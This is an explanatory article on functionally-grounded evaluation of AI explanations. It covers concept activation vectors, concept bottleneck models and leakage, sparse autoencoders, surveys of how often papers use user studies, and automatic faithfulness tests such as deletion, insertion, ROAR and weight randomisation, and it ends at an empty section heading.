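# Evaluating AI explanations without human judges: proxy measures, controlled tasks and benchmarks for concept-based explanations

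## What it means to evaluate an explanation without human judges

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing why a model produced a given output. Deep neural networks compute their outputs through millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading them. An explanation method turns the computation into something a person can read, such as a map of the image regions that mattered or a list of weighted properties like "has stripes". Functionally-grounded evaluation scores how good an explanation is with a formal measure or an automatic test, without using human subjects.

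A researcher can check a classifier's prediction against a label, but the explanation of that prediction usually has no label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary training data as pairs of an input X and a label Y, and uses Z for the cue that leads a model from X to Y. A car classifier might use the body of the car or the highway behind it. If most cars in the data stand on highways, both cues yield the right labels, and it may be impossible to recover Z from the pairs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on automatic evaluation, notes that evaluators face the same problem, because producing a correct explanation to compare against would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

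Inspecting the explanation by eye does not solve this problem. Suppose a map for the prediction "car" highlights the road. Either the explanation method has failed, or it has worked correctly and the classifier depends on roads. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot confidently tell these two cases apart. A map that highlights the car can also mislead, because a faulty method can produce a sensible-looking map for a faulty model.

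### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the taxonomy that most of the field still uses. It sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. We can illustrate the whole taxonomy with an imaginary classifier that labels a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant" and attaches an explanation.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. For example, dermatologists diagnose lesions with the classifier's help, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher counts how many of the classifier's mistakes each group catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps the same experts. They also allow a shortened version of the task, which takes less time and so attracts more volunteers.

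Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. For example, lay participants might see a photograph of a lesion with an explanation and guess whether the classifier answered "malignant". Researchers score the guess against the classifier's answer, not the true diagnosis. Researchers call this task forward simulation, and simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can do it. Participants could instead pick the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in the photograph for the classifier to answer "benign".

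Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no participants. For the skin-lesion classifier, a program could grey out the 10% of pixels that the explanation ranks highest and record how far the score for "malignant" falls. It could also count the properties that the explanation lists, on the assumption that people understand short explanations better. Both numbers are proxy measures, computable quantities that stand in for explanation quality.

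Functionally-grounded tests cost little and need no ethics approval, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate for a class of models that someone has already validated with people, or for a regulariser (a training term that pushes a model toward some property, such as using few features) with the same kind of support. If experiments have shown that doctors can follow small decision trees, a researcher who makes small decision trees more accurate need not repeat the experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a proxy may also be acceptable when a method is not yet mature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is broad, since almost every method is immature when it is first published, and they don't specify when a method becomes mature enough to need testing with people. Their closing advice is stricter. They ask that the claim match the type of evaluation,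 so researchers who claim that a method helps dermatologists would need to test it with dermatologists.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) were still asking for the same link nine years later. They complain that researchers optimise automatic metrics without checking whether those metrics track usefulness in any application. They propose treating the value of a property such as sparsity or stability as a hypothesis about one specific human task, which experiments must support.

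"Proxy task" has two opposite uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for tests without humans. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use it for a simplified task given to people. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and predicted what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content. They place this close to human-grounded evaluation, so the warning in their title is about a kind of user study and isn't direct evidence about automatic scores. "Proxy measure" avoids the confusion because it refers only to computed scores. The term "human-grounded" also varies in meaning. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply it to their framework because it compares a model with annotations that people made earlier. But they ran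 no user study, so their test is functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 taxonomy.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Explanation quality" covers at least two properties, faithfulness and plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people.

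Suppose that doctors photographed most of the malignant lesions in the training data with a ruler beside them, and that the imaginary skin-lesion classifier learned to respond to the ruler. Dermatologists asked to judge explanations of this classifier would prefer a false one to the true one. They would find an explanation that marks the lesion's ragged border convincing, although the classifier doesn't rely on the border. They would probably take an explanation that marks the ruler for a malfunction, although it correctly shows what the classifier responds to and would give the hospital a reason not to use it.

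Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude user performance, a less obvious choice that they defend with a thought experiment. Suppose a system explains a text classifier's decisions by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result. The system is useful even though its highlights never reflect what the classifier computed. The users' improved performance shows only that the plausibility of the highlights was correlated with the classifier's accuracy.

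Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 condition is that people validate a proxy, while Jacovi and Goldberg want people kept out of the evaluation. These demands are compatible because proxies can stand for different things. If a researcher counts the properties in an explanation because short explanations are supposed to help readers, only readers can confirm that they do. If a researcher greys out pixels to test whether an explanation is faithful, readers can't help, and the measure needs checking against a case where the correct explanation is available. A controlled task supplies such a case because its builder fixes the data or the model, and so knows or can measure the correct explanation. A faithfulness score can therefore be sound evidence of faithfulness without a user study, but it isn't evidence of usefulness.

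A faithful explanation can still be of little use. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient, and give the example of a map that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found on a mammogram but adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies the model, the two will disagree on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that searching for one such counter-example after another is unproductive. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use.

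### The explanations under test

Attribution maps were the first explanations to be tested this way, and they are still tested very often. An attribution map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. One way to compute it is to cover patches of an image in grey and measure how much the prediction changes. Another is to take the gradient. The score for a pixel at position (a, b) is then the derivative ∂h_k(x)/∂x_{a,b}, where h_k(x) is the model's raw score for class k on image x. A large value means that a small change in that pixel would change the class score a lot.

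However, pixels may be the wrong unit for explanations. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) observe that pixel weights can only show which parts of one image mattered, whereas people tend to reason by grouping similar things. A map that highlights a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Concept-based explanations address this by scoring concepts, which are properties that people can name and that a model may detect or use.

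**Concept activation vectors.** Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for doing this with a network that somebody has already trained. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, say striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations a_l(x), the list of numbers that layer l produces for each picture x. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v_C, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing toward the concept's side. The method next asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for class k:

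$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(a_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here h_{l,k} is the part of the network that runs from layer l to the score for class k. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of inputs in the class for which the answer is yes:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\right]$$

X_k is the set of inputs with label k, N_k is the number of those inputs, and the term under the sum equals 1 when the derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. If the derivative for "striped" is positive on 150 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of the derivative, so a barely measurable sensitivity contributes as much as a strong one.

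Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. To filter out meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the TCAV scores differ from 0.5. The test cannot show, however, that the vector represents the concept it is named after. When they used a CAV trained on pictures of CEOs to sort striped images, pinstripes ranked as the most CEO-like, presumably because of the CEOs' suits. Yeh and colleagues describe another limit of the TCAV score. It indicates whether a concept is related to the prediction, but several tested concepts may be mildly related while the decisive one is missing from the analyst's list.

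**Concept bottleneck models.** The second main approach builds the concepts into the model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two functions. The first, g, maps an input x to k predicted concept values, and the second, f, maps those values to the label:

$$x \;\to\; \hat{c} = g(x) \;\to\; \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) for knee X-rays, for example, first predicts ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and then predicts the grade of arthritis from them. The explanation comes with the prediction, because the grade depends on the image only through the predicted concept values, ĉ. Koh and colleagues trained the two functions, g from image to concepts and f from concepts to label, in three ways. The independent version fits f to the true concept values. The sequential version trains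 g first and then fits f to its predictions. The joint version trains both together on a weighted sum of label error and concept error, so label error also influences the predicted concepts. All three need training images annotated with concepts, which are costly to obtain. Later variants remove that requirement, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes.

A CBM, unlike an ordinary network, permits a test called concept correction, in which someone replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, before the model predicts the label. If the model gave "bone spur" a value of 0.9 and the radiologist knows that the shadow is an artefact, she sets the value to 0 and f computes the grade again. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes the value inside the model, not the concept in reality. Their example is swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing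 it. Correcting the value for swelling can still improve the prediction, because the model can use the correlation, even though reducing the swelling would not improve the joint.

An input edit changes one concept in the input and leaves the rest as it was. Klotz and colleagues, for instance, built pairs of synthetic bird pictures that differ only in whether the belly is solid or striped. A correction compares f(ĉ) with f applied to the same list after one value is replaced, so it tests only the second half of a CBM. An edit tests the whole model, because it compares f(g(x)) with f(g(x′)), where x′ is the edited input. If the striped belly also shifts the predicted value for wing colour, that change also feeds into the label prediction. Input edits work on any model, with or without a bottleneck, but they are hard to make with real images, whose attributes seldom change one at a time.

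**Leakage** is the main reason to doubt that a CBM's explanation is faithful by construction. It occurs when predicted concept values carry label information beyond what the named concepts mean. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. They gave a CBM two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and trained it to predict whether a digit was odd or even, using data from which they had removed every 4 and 5. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could not support better than chance accuracy, yet the model reached 69%. This happened even though they trained the model sequentially, without using the odd-or-even labels to train its first half. Leakage was possible because the model outputs a probability for each concept, and a digit that looks slightly more like a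 4 gets a slightly higher one. Those small differences contain information about how the image compares with the others, and f learned to predict the label from them.

Missing concepts make the effect worse. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made a label positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts held. A network given the true values of only two concepts scored an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts in its bottleneck scored 0.999, so its values for those concepts evidently also carried information about the third.

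The formal definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms:

- Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), that is, when the predicted value of concept i carries more information about the label than its true value does.
- Inter-concept leakage occurs when I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j), so that the predicted value of one concept carries extra information about another.

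Researchers can only estimate these quantities, because the predicted values are typically continuous. A low estimate can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a task-leakage score of 0.0017 for an architecture called ECBM, against 0.0523 for a standard CBM. ECBM scores lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts are a poor explanation of the prediction.

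Most of the literature treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga partly disagrees, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model with no leakage loses accuracy as a result. On this view, some leakage is benign as long as the model still responds properly to concept corrections. This is a reasonable defence of such models as tools, but a weaker defence of their explanations, because a user who reads the concept values still cannot fully reconstruct how the model reached its label. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes this and replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list has the same problem. Either way, a CBM's explanation needs testing as much as an attribution map does, consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

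**Concepts without labels.** CAVs and CBMs both presuppose that someone has written down the concepts. A third group of methods extracts candidates from the model's activations alone. Sparse autoencoders are among the most widely used, according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation vector a, encodes it as a usually longer list of numbers z, and decodes z into a reconstruction â. In one standard version, training minimises

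$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, with weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this is done because a dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few. The sparsity penalty often leads individual entries of z, called features, to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of the Byzantine Empire.

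The features have no names at first. A common way to name one is to show a language model some texts on which the feature is high and others on which it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. Even then, the feature may not match a human concept. Klotz and colleagues list the known failures. One concept can split across several features, so "striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can develop blind spots that more specialised features cover, and concepts that often occur together can merge. A test of such an explanation therefore has to establish whether the feature tracks the property in its name, and separately whether the model's output depends on that feature.

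## How published research evaluates explanations, and why proxies dominate

Researchers disagree about which kind of evaluation is most common. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, write that most work in machine learning and computer science relies on functional evaluation. According to *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the most common methods involve user studies. Several reviews have counted how often each kind is used, and their results depend on which field's papers they included. Functional evaluation is the most common kind at the large machine-learning conferences, but not in every field that uses explanations.

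### Counts from the large conferences

The most careful count is by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences, held between 2014 and 2020, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and then read the main text of every relevant paper. Of these papers, 312 introduced a new explanation method, and they evaluated it as follows:

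- 58% used some quantitative evaluation.
- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that look reasonable.
- 22% ran a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts.

Multiplying the last two figures gives about 5% of method papers with an expert study, or roughly 16 papers in seven years.

The categories overlap, and "quantitative" is a little broader than functionally-grounded, because a user study can also produce numbers. The ranking holds anyway. Even if the 22% of papers with user studies were all among the 58% with quantitative evaluation, 36% would still have evaluated quantitatively without a user study, well above 22%. Over the period, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. Authors who stopped relying on anecdotes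 apparently turned mostly to automatic tests.

Newer figures show a similar pattern. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers published between 2023 and 2025 at three major machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. Faithfulness tests are only one kind of functionally-grounded evaluation, so the share of papers using any such evaluation is probably higher. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31% of the papers. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate. The percentages also reflect what the papers claim, which may differ from what their experiments established.

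The two surveys' figures for user studies, 22% and 11%, do not show a decline, because the surveys covered different venues. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on vision, language, data mining and the web. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their own procedure to the 2025 editions of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), they found user studies in 19% and 20% of explainability papers, close to the earlier 22%.

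### Why another survey found only 0.7%

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a research librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI". Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting human evaluation. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

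The gap between 22% and 0.7% is partly due to differences in which papers were included. Nauta and colleagues calculated their percentage only from papers that introduced an explanation method at a prominent conference, where reviewers might expect some test of it. The Scopus pool includes nearly every paper that mentions explainable AI, except reviews and workshop papers. Many of these presumably apply an existing method to a new dataset and were not meant to evaluate the explanations.

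The rest comes from how each team looked for user studies. Nauta and colleagues read the papers. Suh and colleagues filtered papers by the wording of their titles and abstracts, read only the 253 that passed, and counted the other 18,001 as having no human study. To pass, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "User study" and "we recruited 200 participants" don't meet this requirement. Baer and colleagues' abstract, for instance, reports a user study with 200 people but contains none of the required combinations.

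The true number is therefore very likely higher than 128. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many. If all 607 belonged to the Scopus pool, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. They chose the factor of ten as an illustration rather than estimating it, so the true share could be above 7%. Their result is good evidence that few abstracts mention a test with people, but weaker evidence about how many papers contain one.

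A shortage of user studies also doesn't prove that proxy measures are common, because a paper can omit both. Suh and colleagues did not count automatic tests of explanations. The papers they read that had no human study usually offered the algorithm's performance as evidence, sometimes with a few sample outputs. Some compared explanations with labels that people had made earlier, which Suh and colleagues did not accept as human validation. The claim that functionally-grounded evaluation is the most common form therefore depends on the conference surveys.

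### Fields that ask experts

Cancer imaging is a clear exception. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that used explanation methods on scans such as mammograms and CT images. Of these, 193 reported some validation of the explanations. Experts or users provided it in 104 studies, and 74 combined several methods, most often expert feedback with something else. Only 10 used quantitative metrics, and 8 compared the explanations with established clinical or biological knowledge. (These categories overlap slightly.) The other 178 studies reported no validation.

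The expert checks were also weaker than the term "validation" suggests, because clinicians typically judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, which measures plausibility and not faithfulness. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that the metrics in the 10 quantitative studies, such as AUC, mostly evaluated the model's predictions, not its explanations. Proxies therefore do not dominate in cancer imaging, but the field offers little evidence that its explanations are faithful or help doctors.

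People who use explanation methods in their own projects seem to evaluate explanations more like the cancer researchers than like conference authors. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, how they had checked explanations in a recent project. Comparison with expert knowledge was the most common answer (44%), ahead of quantitative metrics (35%) and user studies (12%). Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is too small for precise comparisons, but it suggests that the metrics in conference papers have not become routine elsewhere.

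### How good the user studies are

Pičulin and colleagues criticised most of the 607 papers they collected. Most of the user studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and settings that differed greatly from the real users and applications. Most also lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, meaning one that contains no real information about the model. Without a placebo, a researcher can't tell whether participants benefited from the explanation's content or merely liked being given an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* proposes that nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will raise satisfaction compared with none. If that is right, a study that compares an explanation with no explanation is almost certain to produce a favourable result.

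Other reviews report similar faults. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three domain experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists missing participant details, unclear procedures and unspecified measures as common problems. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, many of them crowd workers, who may not behave as real users would. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* reports that few studies with doctors test whether their results are statistically significant.

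Pičulin and colleagues use these findings to argue for less reliance on functional evaluation. They hold that explainable AI exists to satisfy the needs of society, so a method's value lies in what it does for people. They argue that researchers don't know how valuable their methods are, because scores computed without people can't establish this and existing user studies are too poor to do so. They want higher standards for user studies and more recognition for good ones.

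The argument is convincing for claims about usefulness, but user studies have to improve first. If most are as weak as the 607 papers suggest, replacing a sound automatic test with a typical user study would make the evidence worse. The premise also leaves out claims about faithfulness, which even a well-designed user study can't settle, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

### Why researchers use proxies

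Baer and colleagues attribute the rarity of user studies partly to cost and time, and their own experiment illustrates both. It tested how well people can predict a simulated classifier's decisions when its explanations are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, obtained approval from their university's ethics board, and recruited 200 people, about 50 for each level. Every participant went through instructions, a comprehension check, 20 training trials, 20 test trials and a questionnaire. The experiment covered one style of explanation on one artificial task. Adding a fifth level would have required about 50 more people, whereas a researcher using an automatic score would only have had to run a program once more. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) also describes a series of studies in real settings as time-consuming. Those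 studies found that popular explanation methods did not improve people's decisions.

Ethics approval adds a step even to modest projects. Moshkovitz and colleagues went through a Harvard review board for their questionnaire. Recruitment also raises ethical objections. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who point out that crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are largely unregulated and pay workers poorly. An experiment on stored images and a trained network avoids these problems, although people may have labelled the images under the same conditions.

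The number of variants that researchers need to compare may be the hardest obstacle to human evaluation. Nauta and colleagues quote the observation that small changes to a method's parameters can easily generate thousands of different explanations, far more than human studies could evaluate. A method with five settings, each of which can take four values, has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. At 50 participants per version, a full comparison would need 51,200 people. An automatic score can rank all the versions, and researchers could then test the best few with people. Some uses rule out human participants entirely. Nauta and colleagues would like to include explanation metrics in a model's training objective, and volunteers could not rate explanations at every training step.

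Automatic tests are also easier to repeat. Given the same model, data, code and random seed, a second laboratory should obtain the same score. The results of user studies depend on who takes part and how the researchers word the task, and one critic quoted by Nauta and colleagues calls them "rarely replicable or even comparable". Usability researchers have warned that testing an early design with users can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one, and some researchers therefore defend proxies as a first filter.

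Publication habits probably reinforce these practical reasons. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 77% of the conference papers they surveyed as mainly proposing a new method, and 74% as comparing against existing ones. Authors who propose a new method need a result they can compare with those of earlier methods, and a shared automatic score provides one. A user study would have to include the earlier methods as extra conditions, each with its own participants. No settled rule requires such a study either, since *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* finds no consensus on whether user evaluation is crucial. In their position papers, Pičulin and colleagues ask the community to give more credit for good user studies, and Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for more credit for evaluation design in general, which implies that both groups consider the present rewards too small. The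 evidence for this explanation is indirect, however, because the surveys show what conferences accept but don't compare accepted papers with rejected ones. User studies are more common at venues for human-computer interaction, which fits an explanation based on local habits but could equally reflect differences in training or research questions.

### Convenience and validity

Automatic scores appeal to researchers because they are cheap and fast, avoid the need for ethics approval, and can be used to test many variants. A worthless score would have the same advantages, so they don't show that a particular score measures the quality of an explanation. Nor does widespread use, since a score can become standard simply because earlier papers used it. Repeatability matters because a measure that changes at random can't be trusted, but a biased measure can give the same wrong answer every time.

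Some arguments for leaving people out concern validity. Participants may blame an explanation for a fault in the model. Nauta and colleagues also cite researchers who hold that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expect, and so penalise methods that follow the network more accurately. An automatic test can avoid both errors, but its designers still have to show that it does.

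Much of the automatic testing in the literature lacks even this advantage. Nauta and colleagues sorted evaluations by twelve properties of explanations. Papers most often measured coherence (agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs) and output-completeness (how far the explanation accounts for the model's output). Correctness, their term for faithfulness, was measured less often. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often coherence. A common test of coherence compares the explanation with one that domain knowledge would lead people to expect, such as the region of an image where the object is. This test needs no participants, but it rewards agreement with human expectations, the bias that excluding people was meant to avoid. For the imaginary skin-lesion classifier that relies on rulers, an explanation that correctly marks the ruler would score lower than one that marks the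 lesion.

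## Scores computed from the model when the correct explanation is unknown

An evaluator can compare explanations with the model's behaviour instead of with human expectations. Most such tests change the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and record how much the output changes. They work on any trained network because they don't require a known correct explanation, but without one, nobody can check the scores directly.

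### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two best-known tests, deletion and insertion, as an alternative to checking whether a map's highlights fall inside a box people drew around the object.

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance in the attribution map.
2. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the intact image.
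3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as zero, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left, plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. Suppose the imaginary skin-lesion classifier gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 on an image with four patches. Removing the patches in one map's order produces probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.21. Another map's order produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, for an area of 0.54, so the first map scores better.

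For insertion, the evaluator instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance. A larger area is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues tested explanations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their method, also called RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, an older method that uses gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

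These numbers depend on what replaces the missing pixels, so scores that use different fillings are not comparable. If the evaluator inserts an oval region into a plain grey canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used blur for insertion, and found that it raised every method's score. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

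Redundant inputs cause a separate problem. For example, the function f(a,b) = max(a,b) outputs 1 when a = b = 1. If removing an input means setting it to 0, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0. An evaluator who removes one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A full deletion curve does show the drop, but its area depends on where the explanation ranks the second copy. If we add an input c that the function ignores, the ranking a, b, c produces the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0 and an area of 0.50, while the ranking a, c, b produces 1, 1, 1, 0 and a worse area of 0.83. Insertion from a blank start produces 0, 1, 1, 1 for both rankings, because a alone is enough. An explanation therefore has to find every input that can sustain the output to score well on deletion, but only one sufficient set to score well on insertion.

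The two tests can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), XRAI, which scores whole regions, beat Integrated Gradients, which scores pixels, on ImageNet insertion (0.40 against 0.27). XRAI did worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.086 against 0.029). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the shape of the maps. Spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in secondary evidence early, while sharp maps do better on deletion.

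That paper prefers deletion, as does *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), because the early steps largely determine either score and those of deletion stay close to a real image. The argument is reasonable, but it also favors the two papers' own methods, which did less well than RISE on insertion.

### Retraining after deletion

Deleting pixels also soon produces images unlike real ones. A network that has never seen photographs full of grey holes may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the lost information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images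 damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, since the remaining pixels held enough information for a fairly accurate classifier.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked fraction of pixels with the mean colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking should lower accuracy more, and any useful ranking should lower it more than a random one does.

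Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone. On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better.

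This method requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs each, for a total of 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for a smaller comparison and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet was not feasible.

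Retraining also changes the model being tested. Suppose that a and b are always equal in the data and that the original network uses only a. An explanation that names a is correct, but after the evaluator removes a, the new network learns from b and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues accept that unchanged accuracy is therefore ambiguous, and recommend testing several levels of removal to find the point where the last redundant copy disappears. This helps detect redundancy, but it can't show which copy the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more an indicator of a dataset's key features than a test of a particular model.

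A retrained network can even learn from the shape of the deleted region. If a map traces the outline of a dog, deleting the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped gap, and the new network can recognise the class from that gap. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects results. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), reduces the effect and skips retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

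A map's smoothness also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed its own method's maps, and their ROAR result improved to match that of two rival methods. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must come from something else.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead trains the model in advance on images with missing patches, so that such images are not new to it during evaluation. The method chooses the patches independently of the image and its class, so their positions carry no information about the label. The evaluator then checks whether the importance a map assigns to the deleted patches correlates with the drop in the output. This solves both problems for a network trained this way, but a hospital that wants to check the explanations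 of a network already in use would have to retrain it.

### Randomising the model's weights

A more basic check tests whether an explanation depends on the trained model at all. The evaluator computes an explanation map, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. The randomised network has lost what it learned, so the explanation should change. In a related test, the evaluator trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares the two networks' explanations.

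An edge detector shows why the weight-randomisation check is useful. Hooker and colleagues included one among their controls, a fixed filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness. Its output often looks like a sensible explanation because objects have edges, but the filter doesn't use the network, so randomising the weights would leave its map unchanged.

Failing this check can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method's explanations are correct. For example, a method that multiplied every pixel by a number computed from the weights would pass because its map would change after randomisation, yet the map wouldn't show which pixels mattered. An unchanged map should also be interpreted with care, because the result depends on how the evaluator compares the two maps. A comparison that ignores small shifts in importance will classify more maps as unchanged than a strict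 one.

### What the published measures cover

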